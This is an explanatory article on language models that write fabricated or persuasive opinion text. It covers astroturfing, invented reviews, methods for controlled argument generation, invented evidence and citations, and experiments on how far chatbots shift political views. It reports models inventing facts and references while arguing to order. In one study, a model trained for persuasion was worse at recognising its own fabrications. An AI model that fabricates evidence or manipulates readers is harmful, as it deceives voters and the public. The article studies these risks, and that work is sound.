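# Fabricated and persuasive opinion text from language models: misuse and safeguards

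## What is fabricated or persuasive opinion text, and why did it become a worry?

Opinion text is writing that argues for a view or expresses a judgement. Examples include newspaper columns, forum arguments, product reviews and the comments citizens send to a government agency about a proposed rule. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write all of these far faster than people can, for either side of a question and in whatever voice the user asks for.

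An opinion column carries weight partly because of who wrote it, and a pile of letters partly because so many people took the trouble to write. *DYPLOC* (Hua, Sreevatsa and Wang, 2021) presents a system for writing forum replies and newspaper opinion pieces, and describes opinion articles as conveying their authors' "values, beliefs, and stances". A language model can produce the same wording even when nobody holds the view it expresses.

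### Facts, authors and numbers

Opinion text is fabricated when it cites false facts, names a false author, or misstates how many people agree with it.

Invented facts are the most familiar case. In *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation*, Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) trained a model to write one-sentence arguments on a chosen topic, side and point of emphasis. When they requested an argument for gun control that focused on homicides, the output was a claim, attributed to unnamed research, that defensive gun use prevents more than 80 percent of gun-related violent crimes. The claim ended in a bracketed reference number with no reference attached and, if anything, supported the wrong side. An automatic quality scorer still gave it 0.96 out of 1. The scorer was trained on people's answers about whether they would recommend an argument to a friend for a speech, so a high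 score means that an argument sounds usable but is no evidence that it is true.

A persona is an invented identity under which someone writes or publishes text, and it can do damage even when the facts in the text are right. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes a model from the software company Salesforce that takes a short code specifying the kind of text to write. Given the code for reviews and the words "A knife", it wrote a four-star review by an invented customer who had bought the knives for a husband, who used them "on everything from chicken breasts to beef tenderloin". This was only a sample in a research paper, but on a shop's website it would deceive customers even if the knives were good.

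Opinion texts can mislead people about how many hold a view, even if no single text contains a false statement. Suppose a trade association has a model write 5,000 letters against a new rule, each in different words, and files them with an agency under 5,000 names. Every letter might make a fair argument, but the agency would think thousands of people had written when all the letters came from one association. This is called astroturfing, which means making a paid or centrally run campaign look like spontaneous public support. With a model, such a campaign no longer needs identical form letters, which would give it away.

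Text can also deceive without any of these falsehoods. Someone might write, "I have never had the flu. I take my vitamins every day." Both sentences may be true, yet a reader can conclude that vitamins prevent flu. Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, give a version joined by "because" as an example of false causality. They collected arguments on 100 topics from ChatGPT, and GPT-4, a stronger model, flagged fallacies in 21 percent of them. The figures for two smaller models, Llama-2 and Mistral, were 55 and 38 percent. Newer systems have long since replaced the three tested models, so these rates are out of date, but the kind of error matters because a fact-checker checking each claim separately can miss it.

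Persuasive text aims to change the reader's mind, and much of it is honest, such as a doctor's article urging vaccination. Deceptive text leaves the reader with a false belief about the subject, the author or how much support a view has. Offensive text insults or demeans people, and it can be sincere, appear under the writer's real name and persuade no one. One post can be all three, but deceptive and offensive text need different remedies, because fact-checking does not address slurs and a slur filter will not catch a polite letter from an invented citizen.

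It is also not deceptive in itself for one party to write words that another signs. Politicians employ speechwriters, and executives employ ghostwriters. The person who delivers the speech exists, has adopted its contents and will have to answer for them. A model that drafts a candidate's speech uses the same ability that could supply an invented persona with a weekly column. Hua and colleagues name essay writing and speech drafting as uses for their system. *ARGUS* (Hu, 2026) describes a generator that plans its arguments around the presumed beliefs of the audience, and lists debate education, writing assistance and policy analysis as uses. Researchers also generate persuasive text to study it. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) varies the structure and themes of generated arguments to learn which choices are associated with better ones. A ban on all persuasive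 machine-written text would prohibit these uses too.

### Predicting the next word

A language model learns from a large body of text to estimate which word is likely to come next. In symbols, it learns $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$, the probability of the word $x_i$ given all the words before it. To write, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. (In practice the units are often fragments of words.)

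That calculation does not check whether the result is true. Keskar and colleagues gave their model a made-up web address in the style of CNN's, dated September 2007, for a story about a US president meeting a British prime minister. The model produced a news report in which George W. Bush met Tony Blair, and it included a quotation from Blair. The report is a very plausible continuation of the address, but Blair had left office in June 2007.

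In *The workweek is the best time to start a family*, Gretz, Bilu and colleagues (2020) tried to measure how often such output is true. The title is a claim their model produced in response to a motion to lengthen the workweek. The team, at IBM, asked a professional debater to check 63 generated claims that raters had classed as factual. The debater judged 34 true and 7 false. Most of the others turned out to be opinions, or mixtures of opinion and fact. Three of the false claims, including one linking flu vaccination to serious health complications, were already common in public debate, as one would expect from a program that learns from what people write. The sample was small and had a single judge, and the team concluded only that the claims were "often, but certainly not always" true.

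One of the two main ways to get opinion text out of a language model is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, chosen collection of text so that its output comes to resemble that collection. Gretz and colleagues fine-tuned one version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, on 10,669 highly rated arguments and another on about 55,000 claims from newspaper articles. Both versions then generated claims on 96 new topics, and software filtered out the weakest. Raters found 57 percent of the first version's remaining claims, and 79.5 percent of the second's, both plausible and clearly for or against the motion. Schiller and colleagues needed only one graphics card and about five days to fine-tune a model that could argue both sides of eight controversies.

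Prompting means giving a model text to continue, now usually an instruction in ordinary language, without changing the model itself. The wording can matter a good deal. When Mouchel and colleagues added a definition of logical fallacies, two examples and an instruction to avoid fallacies to their prompt, Llama-2's fallacy rate fell from 55 to 21 percent.

Prompting a model, without fine-tuning it, is now enough for most purposes. In 2020 Gretz and colleagues asked their fine-tuned GPT-2 for 20 claims about subsidising COVID-19 drugs. Four were coherent and relevant, and one of the rest called for making artificial sweeteners in food a crime. By 2026 Hu could use general-purpose models such as GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. Even the simplest method Hu compared, a single prompt with an instruction to be persuasive, scored between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 for coherence. Another model did the scoring,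 so the exact figures deserve some caution.

It also matters who runs the model. A hosted model runs on the computers of a provider, a company that gives others access to it. Every request passes through the provider, which can refuse it, keep a record or close the account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model, run it and fine-tune it without the developer's supervision, and no one can recall the downloaded copies. Mouchel and colleagues used both kinds of model. They accessed ChatGPT through OpenAI and fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral themselves, adjusting a set of parameters only about 0.12 percent the size of the full model.

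### What the builders warned of

Some of the earliest warnings about machine-written argument came from the people building the systems that produce it. Papers on language technology often end with a short ethics statement. In papers on argument generation, these statements show what the researchers feared and how much they thought they could do about it.

Around 2020, the fear was mostly about content. Gretz and colleagues warned that others could use such systems to generate "a variety of false assertions regarding a topic of interest". Schiller and colleagues warned that such systems could spread disinformation and bias debates in a chosen direction, and added that people often could not tell the output from human arguments. Hua and colleagues wrote that someone might misuse their system "to create fabricated or offensive content", and they tied this risk to the user's control over what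 the system writes, which their work had improved.

Later statements focus more on harm to the reader. *Belief-based Generation of Argumentative Claims* (2021) is an early example, with a method that fits claims to a person's stances on big issues. Its conclusion raises the possibility of manipulation, but calls the work too fundamental for the issue to be critical yet and leaves it to future research. Five years later, Hu's system worked from a description of the audience's beliefs and emotional triggers, and Hu gave this as the reason the danger had grown. Hu's list of harms includes manipulation, disinformation and influence operations, which are organised attempts to shift opinion while hiding who is behind them or why. Mouchel and colleagues had already named interference with democratic processes as another harm.

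The safeguards developed less steadily, and the most elaborate set is also the oldest. Before releasing their model, Keskar and colleagues worked through scenarios of malicious use and had experts at the Partnership on AI, an outside body, review the release plan. They published the model with a code of conduct and an email address where users could report how they were using it. They acknowledged that the code of conduct had no legal force, and released all the trained models.

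Schiller and colleagues, who built on that model, referred readers to its ethics discussion. They also argued that nobody can regulate the development of such models, and that open-sourcing them encourages work on countermeasures that detect their output.

Gretz and colleagues rely on research into the properties of generated text, and on their system arguing both sides, so that a misrepresented side "would be easily uncovered". The second safeguard works for readers who can compare both sets of claims, but a propagandist would presumably publish only one.

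Hua and colleagues asked for "cautious and responsible practices in real-world deployment" but didn't name a practice or say who should adopt one. Mouchel and colleagues were more specific, proposing usage policies, monitoring and detection tools, but no one is in a position to monitor the two downloadable models they had fine-tuned. Hu called for clear disclosure of AI-generated arguments, deployment guidelines that prohibit deceptive use, and more research on detection and provenance (tracing where an argument came from). This is the fullest list since 2019, but it still assigns no task to anyone, and the code for the system is on GitHub.

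Most of these proposals would have to be carried out by somebody else, and none of the statements reports a test of whether a safeguard worked. The statements are still fairly specific by the standards of the field. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,580 ethics statements from papers that the Association for Computational Linguistics published in 2022 and 2023. More than a third identified no ethical issue. Disclaimers were the largest group among the 2023 statements, typically declaring that the work raised no concerns, that the annotators had been paid fairly or that the authors followed the association's code. Misinformation came up more in 2023 than in 2022, which Karamolegkou and colleagues thought might reflect the wider availability of language models. They also surveyed 200 people about their own concerns, and impersonation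 and inauthenticity appeared more often in those answers than in the researchers' statements.

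## How does a language model write opinion text to order?

Without guidance, a language model continues a text in whatever direction its training makes likely. Someone who wants a column against nuclear power has to steer it towards that topic and stance. Researchers call this controllable generation, which means producing text whose topic, stance, content or style the user sets in advance. The early systems for doing this are outdated, but their parts are easier to see than those of a current chatbot, and current models share their main weakness.

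### Codes for topic and side

In 2019, Salesforce trained *CTRL* on 140 GB of text, with a label called a control code in front of each passage to show where it came from. Amazon reviews got one code, Wikipedia articles another, and posts from 45 Reddit forums got codes of their own. Because the codes only recorded the source, nobody had to label the text by hand. The model learned $p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$, the probability of the next word given the words before it and the code $c$.

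To generate text, the user supplies a code and the model continues as passages with that code usually do. Given the opening "My neighbor is" and the code for relationship advice, the model wrote a complaint about people who had "started acting like jerks". Given the same opening and the code for legal advice, it wrote about a neighbour threatening to sue over the use of a pool. A user could also get either praise or a complaint by adding a star rating to the review code.

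CTRL had only around 50 codes, though, according to *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which introduced a rival way of steering text. Two of the seven topics in that paper's comparison, the military and space, had no matching code. A code for a politics forum also set the style of the writing but not which side it took.

Schiller and colleagues added a stance (for or against) to the code. Their codes also named a topic and an aspect, which is the core reason an argument rests on. The code "Nuclear Energy CON cancer" produced a sentence in which unnamed "studies" linked living beside a nuclear plant to cancer.

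The data used to teach the model these codes came from Reddit and the wider web, with up to 1.5 million documents on each of eight controversial topics. One program kept the sentences that argued for or against the topic. A second program, trained on 5,032 arguments marked up by crowdworkers, identified which aspects of the topic those sentences addressed. Sentences with the same topic, stance and aspect went into one training document under one code. The full set contained 1.6 million sentences.

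The software that sorted sentences by side scored 0.77 on a measure where 1 is perfect, so some sentences must have gone into the training set under the wrong label. More importantly, sentences got in if they looked like arguments, and no step checked whether they were true.

### Planning a whole column

A column has to raise several points in a sensible order, which a one-sentence generator cannot do. DYPLOC, a 2021 system from Hua and colleagues, takes a title and an unordered set of "content items". Each item contains entities (names such as "Bill Clinton" or "9/11 attacks") and concepts (general words such as "make" or "happen"). Some items also include a claim, a one-sentence draft of a point to argue.

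The user doesn't have to supply all of this, because helper models can fill in some of it. One example task was to answer a forum post claiming that the September 11 attacks would not have happened under President Al Gore. A helper model added the concepts "mistake" and "administration" to the item about Clinton. Another helper model drafts the claims from the title and the entities.

Hua and colleagues collected 77,245 samples from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and 113,616 from the opinion pages of the *New York Times*. Software extracted the entities and concepts from each human-written text, and DYPLOC learned to reconstruct the text from them. The tests worked in much the same way, so they show how well DYPLOC could write up an outline taken from a person's finished piece, but give much less evidence of whether it could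 decide what was worth arguing.

While writing, DYPLOC makes a separate next-word prediction from each content item and then mixes the predictions:

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \sum_i d(x_i \mid y_{<t})\, p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_i)$$

Here $y_t$ is the next word, $y_{<t}$ is the text already written, and $x_i$ is one of the content items. The term $p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_i)$ is the probability of the next word if the system were writing from that item alone. The term $d(x_i \mid y_{<t})$ is the item's weight at this point in the text, and the weights of all the items add up to 1.

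Suppose a piece about climate change has two items, one on the coal industry and one on deaths from heat, and the next word might be "industry". The coal item gives that word a probability of 0.4, and the heat item gives it 0.1. Early in the piece the weights are 0.7 for coal and 0.3 for heat, so the mixture gives 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.31. After the part on coal, the weights might shift to 0.2 and 0.8. If the two items' probabilities for the word stay the same, the mixture now gives 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16, about half the earlier probability.

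A small network sets the weights by comparing each item with the text so far. During training, the correct weight was 1 for the item behind the current sentence and 0 for the others. In practice, one item usually had nearly all the weight. When Hua and colleagues restricted DYPLOC to the highest-weighted item for each word, its score for overlap with the human-written forum replies fell only from 32.6 to 32.3. Choosing items at random cut the score to 13.0. This suggests that DYPLOC mostly wrote from one item at a time and that the network had learned when to switch items.

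Three human judges compared DYPLOC with two simpler systems on 50 forum replies and 50 newspaper pieces. They ranked DYPLOC's output best 44.7 percent of the time for forum replies and 45.9 percent for newspaper pieces. The figures for the next-best system, which had the same content items but no planning network, were 30.2 and 28.9 percent.

Control over the argument was looser. In a further sample of forum replies, the judges found a clear central argument with a consistent stance in only two thirds of them. They also compared individual sentences with the claims they were meant to express. About 49 percent of the sentences followed from the claim, 3.8 percent contradicted it, and the rest did neither.

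### Plain instructions

In chat models trained to follow instructions, a request such as "write a 600-word column against compulsory organ donation" has replaced the code, the aspect and the content plan. The model still predicts the next word, now conditioned on the instruction instead of the code $c$. But the user can write any instruction, including one for a topic or voice that no developer had thought of.

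Early chat models did not always argue for the side they were assigned. In *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked Vicuna 7B, a small open-weight model, to oppose compulsory organ donation on religious grounds. Its reply instead argued to the user that donation was good. The researchers attributed this to the common practice of training models towards views that most people would accept.

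To keep a model on its assigned side, Li and colleagues had two models debate a topic from opposite sides for several rounds, then fine-tuned a model on the closing statements. They kept 80 of their 710 topics out of training. GPT-4 scored each response by estimating how much of it supported the proposition, without knowing the assigned side. The fine-tuned model kept to its side better, including on the unseen topics. But even in 2024, models failed so rarely that the researchers had to select failures for their human reviewers, because a small random sample would have contained hardly any.

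Mistakes of this kind still happen, and automated checks can miss them. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) describes a debate system built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In one exchange, a simulated user attacked the system's "flat Earth perspective", and the system argued the user's side in reply. Human annotators failed the reply on all four criteria, but six leading models acting as judges passed it on all four.

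### Writing for a particular reader

Users can now usually get the topic and side they want just by asking, so some researchers have turned to adapting the text to its reader. ARGUS, the audience-based system that Hu presented in 2026, works in five stages.

The first stage analyses the proposition and searches the web for background if necessary. The second lists what the audience probably believes and why, what stirs its emotions, what it values, and how the assigned position might fit those values. The third stage, a planner, divides the argument into two to four parts. It assigns each part a main mode of persuasion (logic, emotion, credibility or evidence) and an objection to answer, and runs a separate web search for any part that needs facts. The fourth stage writes the text. The last scores the draft, revises its weakest aspects and keeps the best version.

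Hu gives the example of defending the statement that autonomous cars have safety algorithms. ARGUS predicted that sceptics would dismiss "safety algorithm" as a marketing phrase, so the plan began by defining the term, then moved to features such as automatic emergency braking.

Hu compared ARGUS with four other methods on three underlying models, using 30 propositions from each of three collections. The other methods included a single prompt and a method that had the model revise its own draft. GPT-5.4 compared the arguments in pairs, and Hu used the results to calculate Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, with every method starting at 1500. ARGUS came first in all nine combinations of model and collection, with ratings from 1661 to 1880. The highest rating for any other method was 1592.

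Those gaps probably overstate ARGUS's advantage. The judge's scoring instructions and ARGUS's revision stage list the same five qualities, including persuasiveness, coherence and factual accuracy, so ARGUS was revising its drafts towards the test. When Hu removed parts of the system one at a time, removing the revision stage hurt performance most and removing the audience model hurt it least.

The gaps were also smaller on other measures. In the role of a sceptical reader, GPT-5.4 rated from 1 to 10 how far each argument shifted its position. With GPT-5-mini as the underlying model, ARGUS averaged 7.75 and the single prompt 7.35. Three students ranked arguments for 30 propositions and on average put ARGUS first, though their rankings agreed only weakly (0.24, where 1 means identical rankings). Hu did not measure whether the arguments changed real readers' opinions, leaving that to future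 work.

### Where invented evidence comes from

A code, a content plan or an instruction changes which words are likely, but doesn't check whether they are true. Even a model that has learned a fact can state it wrongly. *CTRL* notes that when a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, a well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Sydney, Melbourne and other cities. A program that picks words at random according to those probabilities will sometimes name the wrong city.

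An instruction to argue for a position adds to the problem because it fixes the conclusion before anyone has looked for evidence. People who write columns and forum arguments usually support their conclusions with studies, figures or quotations, and a model trained on such writing produces text in the same form. If a model has been told to oppose nuclear power and the text so far ends with "Studies show that", it will probably continue with a finding against nuclear power, whether or not any study found it.

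Early systems added details that were not in their input. DYPLOC's content items for one letter to the editor contained the names of presidents and words such as "harm", "respect" and "office". The output quoted somebody as writing that Bill Clinton "has done more harm to the respect of the Presidency" than several predecessors, though none of the items contained a quotation. CTRL, given only the code for science and a cue to start with a title, wrote a report about bacteria and cited a link in the style of a National Geographic address from July 2011.

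Later stages of training can make this worse. Developers commonly train chat models on people's ratings of their answers, and *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this can penalise "I don't know" and reward a confident reply. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model was trained to persuade a reader using a fixed set of evidence. When the researchers asked the model to judge claims it had made that the evidence did not support, it recognised some as unsupported but accepted others as well founded. As training went on, its fabrications became more obvious, yet it got worse at spotting them.

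*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) rated as accurate 81 percent of the claims chatbots made while trying to change people's political views. Some of the inaccurate claims will have been ordinary errors or exaggerations. The figure also comes from conversations, so it does not carry over directly to columns or letters. The comparisons between models are more informative. Extra training for persuasion made chat models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In another comparison, persuasiveness rose by 3.5 points while accuracy fell by 12.5. The most persuasive models made the most checkable claims, and the models that made the most claims tended to be less accurate.

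Invented references are easier to count, because a cited work either exists or does not. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study by Walters and Wilder, who had two models write short literature reviews and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had made up 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 18 percent. Many of the invented references paired a real researcher's name with a nonexistent title, which is hard to notice without looking the work up. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports that experiments between 2023 and 2025 found rates from 19.9 to 91.4 percent. These studies concern academic writing and mostly older models, and the range is too wide to be much help in predicting what any particular system will do now.

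Whether a model invents facts depends at least as much on the task as on the model. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asked five models about facts missing from the supplied text and found no invented answers in 5,760 responses. The models could reply that the text did not give the fact. A model told to defend a claim has no equally easy way to avoid inventing facts, because if it refuses or concedes the point, it has not done what the user asked.

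One remedy is to supply the facts, as *ArgU* (Saha and Srihari, 2023) does. Its generator takes facts as input, along with codes for the side to argue and the pattern of reasoning, such as an appeal to authority. It is factual in the sense that it aims to keep to its input. But software had pulled many of the "facts" in its training data out of the Reddit and web arguments that Schiller and colleagues had collected. The filters tested only for length, the number of facts and the presence of a claim, so a false statement could pass as a fact.

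Searching for real sources helps more. Llama-2's fallacy rate fell from 55 to 37 percent when Mouchel and colleagues gave it passages from Wikipedia. ARGUS searches the web while it plans, but Hu reports that individual passages can still be inaccurate. The worst failures came when the assigned side contradicted the established evidence, because revision could not supply support that did not exist. Instructing the model to be truthful can also help. This instruction is separate from the side the model is told to argue, and *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) varied the two independently.

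Opinion text that cites only real sources can still leave out the best evidence for the other side. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) describes a program that argues from a curated collection of evidence. The collection ends in 2022, so the developers instruct the program to argue as if it were still that year. They acknowledge that competitive debate rewards strategy, which differs from seeking the truth, and that the program may favor arguments that are effective but poorly founded.

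## Does machine-written opinion text change minds?

A text can be fluent, stay on its assigned side and score well with a judging model without changing anyone's opinion. Researchers test whether opinions change with experiments that nearly all follow the same plan. Participants first rate their agreement with a claim, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign them to read either an argument for the claim or something irrelevant, such as a short history of skiing, and ask them to rate their agreement again.

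The change between a person's two ratings is the attitude shift. Some of it has nothing to do with the argument, because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. Researchers therefore compare the average rating after reading, $\bar{y}$, in the two groups:

$$\text{effect} = \bar{y}_{\text{argument}} - \bar{y}_{\text{control}}$$

If both groups start at 50, and the readers of the argument end at 56 while the control group ends at 51, the effect is 5 points.

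Other experiments count the share of people who agree with the claim, and a percentage point in that share is not equivalent to a point on the scale. An average shift of 5 points on the scale might come from everyone moving by 5, or from one person in ten moving by 50. If many people start just below the midpoint, a small shift can turn a large share of them into supporters, so the largest reported effect does not necessarily reflect the largest change in opinion.

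### Single texts

In an early test, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write others on the same subjects. In December 2021 they showed the articles to 8,221 Americans. Each article had a main claim, for instance that Saudi Arabia had committed money to the US–Mexico border wall. Of the people who had read nothing on the subject, 24.4 percent agreed with the main claim, compared with 43.5 percent of those who read GPT-3's articles and 47.4 percent of those who read the original propaganda.

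A gain of 19 percentage points from one short article is unusually large, and the choice of topics probably explains much of it. Few Americans probably had a settled view on Saudi funding for the wall, so the article mostly told them something new and false rather than changing an existing opinion. The experiment does show that a model from 2020 could nearly match working propagandists. Two of the model's 18 articles failed to make the intended claim, and when the researchers excluded those, the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance.

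Opinions on familiar policy questions are harder to change. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022, using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Compared with a neutral text, a generated message raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.62 points out of 100. It raised support for an assault weapons ban by 1.81 points, and for a mixed group of policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave, by 3.15. Messages written by ordinary people raised support by 3.36 points for the smoking ban and 2.35 for the weapons ban. These effects were not statistically different from those of the generated messages. About 94 percent of the people who read a generated message in the weapons experiment thought a human had written it.

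These were first attempts by untrained writers and by models that are now obsolete. A more recent experiment is closer to how people use chatbots today. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked people in Britain to write a paragraph on a political proposal. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from each person's bullet points, which the person could edit until it reflected their opinion. In June 2026, 7,996 new readers rated their agreement with five proposals before and after reading a paragraph for each. Two paragraphs were human-written, two were AI-assisted, and one was a control on a topic such as coral reefs or lighthouses. The AI-assisted paragraphs shifted readers 1.41 points further than the human-written ones.

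That figure is the gap between two kinds of persuasive text, so it isn't comparable to the figures from Bai and colleagues, who compared persuasive text with neutral text. It also came from only 400 of the paragraph pairs. Earlier readers had rated each pair on 20 qualities, such as how clear the writing was and how confident the writer seemed, and the experiment used the 200 pairs that differed most and the 200 that differed least. The AI-assisted paragraph was ahead by 2.87 points in the pairs that made very different impressions, but had no measurable advantage in the pairs that made similar ones.

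Röttger and colleagues had also found that the models changed the impression most when the person's own writing was weak. This may mean that AI assistance helps poor arguers catch up with good ones but does little for people who already argue well. The experiment left out the pairs in the middle, so 1.41 points is not an estimate for the typical user either.

Newer models seem to do better than GPT-3.5 at the same task. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* included 200-word messages by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and its comparisons imply that each model's messages moved readers by about 7 points. Some of the difference from the American results may come from the issues, because the team chose some that had moderate public support to begin with, which left room for opinions to shift. In a comparison described by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues in *Persuasion with Large Language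 Models*, a survey of research published up to October 2025, political messages by GPT-4 were about as persuasive as those of professional consultants.

### Conversations

A chatbot can answer the reader's objections, which a column cannot, and it can also say more. The largest comparison of conversation with static text is again *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 76,977 British adults took part and 19 models argued about 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o shifted people 2.94 points further than reading its 200-word message did, an increase of 41 percent. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52 percent.

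Tailoring the argument to the person added very little. Giving the model the participant's initial rating and reasons, or training it on data about people's age, politics and other characteristics, raised the effect by 0.43 points on average. This fits Hu's finding that the model of the audience was the most dispensable part of ARGUS.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments were much larger than the earlier ones that found no gain, so they deserve more weight on whether conversation is more persuasive. They are less informative about why, because nine minutes of chat contain far more argument than 200 words, and the extra effect may come as much from the quantity of argument as from the dialogue.

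Other researchers have tested conversations about whom to vote for, a subject on which people usually do have firm views. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates, during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Brief chats moved people in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The effects were larger than those usually found for video advertisements, but the comparison is rough because the advertisement figures came from earlier experiments with other participants.

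Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with a campaign video. They ran two experiments with 19,145 participants in all. In the first, in August 2025, some participants watched a campaign video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others chatted with one of four models arguing for the same policy, and a placebo group watched a nonpolitical video. Compared with the placebo, the campaign video raised the share of people supporting the policy by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3.

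The two groups did not get equal exposure. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, enough for perhaps 75 to 150 words at ordinary speaking speed. The median conversation ran to seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote 614 words, at least four times as many. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the models argued better than the campaigners or only for longer.

It also rests on one video about one issue. Chen and colleagues had planned a second comparison, on the minimum wage, but because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the video. They took the video's effect from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the participants. The adjusted estimate was 5.9 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

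That earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and others, 2025), found no difference between a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and videos of the same length. The newer result suggests that models improved within a few months, although the newer study also changed one issue and one video, which could account for part of the difference.

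*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders who had the same medium and the same time. The study covered 18,978 text conversations and offered cash prizes of up to £1,000 to the best human persuaders. Participants did not know in advance which kind of conversation they would get, and a chat about a neutral topic served as the control. Ordinary people shifted their partners' opinions by 4.7 points. A group of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points on issues they had chosen and spent about eight hours researching. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

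Forty-three of the debaters came back after two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the model and see what it would have said in their place. They reached 9.7 points, still about 4 behind the models. An unrestricted model wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken a minute and a half. The models lost their lead only when the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as a person, which brought them level with the coached debaters.

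### More claims, true or false

That last result suggests that the models persuade better than people because they make more factual claims. In the contests with debaters, an unrestricted model made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and a restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and machine persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. This is consistent with the earlier *Levers* experiments, in which telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive.

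Chen and colleagues used the same instruction and found no overall benefit. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT-5 much less so. In their conversations, how far people changed their views was unrelated to the use of sources and numbers, but strongly related to suggestions for action, such as phoning a state representative. They did not vary these tactics at random, so a chatbot may have suggested phoning a representative because the person was already being persuaded. Still, the conflicting results are a reason for caution about any single account of what persuades people, including the theory that facts do.

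If persuasion depends on the number of facts, it matters whether they have to be true. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy in the *Levers* experiments might arise because false claims persuade better than true ones, or just because a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong.

The evidence favours the second. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it was no more persuasive. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction made about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30 percent of them inaccurate. The averages were under 6 claims and 16 percent.

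False claims did not account for the persuasion, but they did not put people off either. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues with debaters and other persuaders, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A propagandist therefore gains nothing from making a model lie, but has no reason to check its facts.

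### Why effects may be smaller outside surveys

These experiments paid participants for their time. In the *Levers* experiments, participants averaged seven turns, though they could stop after two and keep the basic fee. But they had signed up for a study and had nothing else on the screen. On a phone, a political chatbot competes with everything else, and most people will never start the conversation. According to Noels and colleagues, the 2025 study of chatbots and campaign videos estimated that the cost of getting voters to engage with a chatbot made it hard to use on a large scale.

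*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues from this that a message's effect on a population depends on how many people see it as well as how far it moves each of them. Suppose a chatbot shifts everyone it talks to by 10 points, but only one adult in 1,000 talks to it. The average shift across all adults is 0.01 points. A column that shifts its readers by 2 points and reaches one adult in 50 has four times that effect. Audience size varies far more than persuasiveness, so writing a better message may matter much less than reaching more people.

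In most of the experiments, participants also gave their second rating straight after the text or conversation. When researchers measured the effect again later, much of it had gone. Between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month in the *Levers* experiments, as did about a third of the effect after more than a month in Lin and colleagues' election experiments. In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in their attitude experiments again five to ten months later. The models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

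With 85 percent of the effect lost within a year, one conversation in spring would do little to change an autumn vote. Still, the remaining 1.9 points is a lot for a single chat with a median length of 14 minutes, and people who use chatbots regularly may have many such chats. None of these experiments measured the effect of repeated conversations over months.

The follow-up also helps address the concern that participants may say what they think the researchers want to hear. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Politeness towards a researcher is unlikely to last ten months, so at least the part of the effect that remained is probably real.

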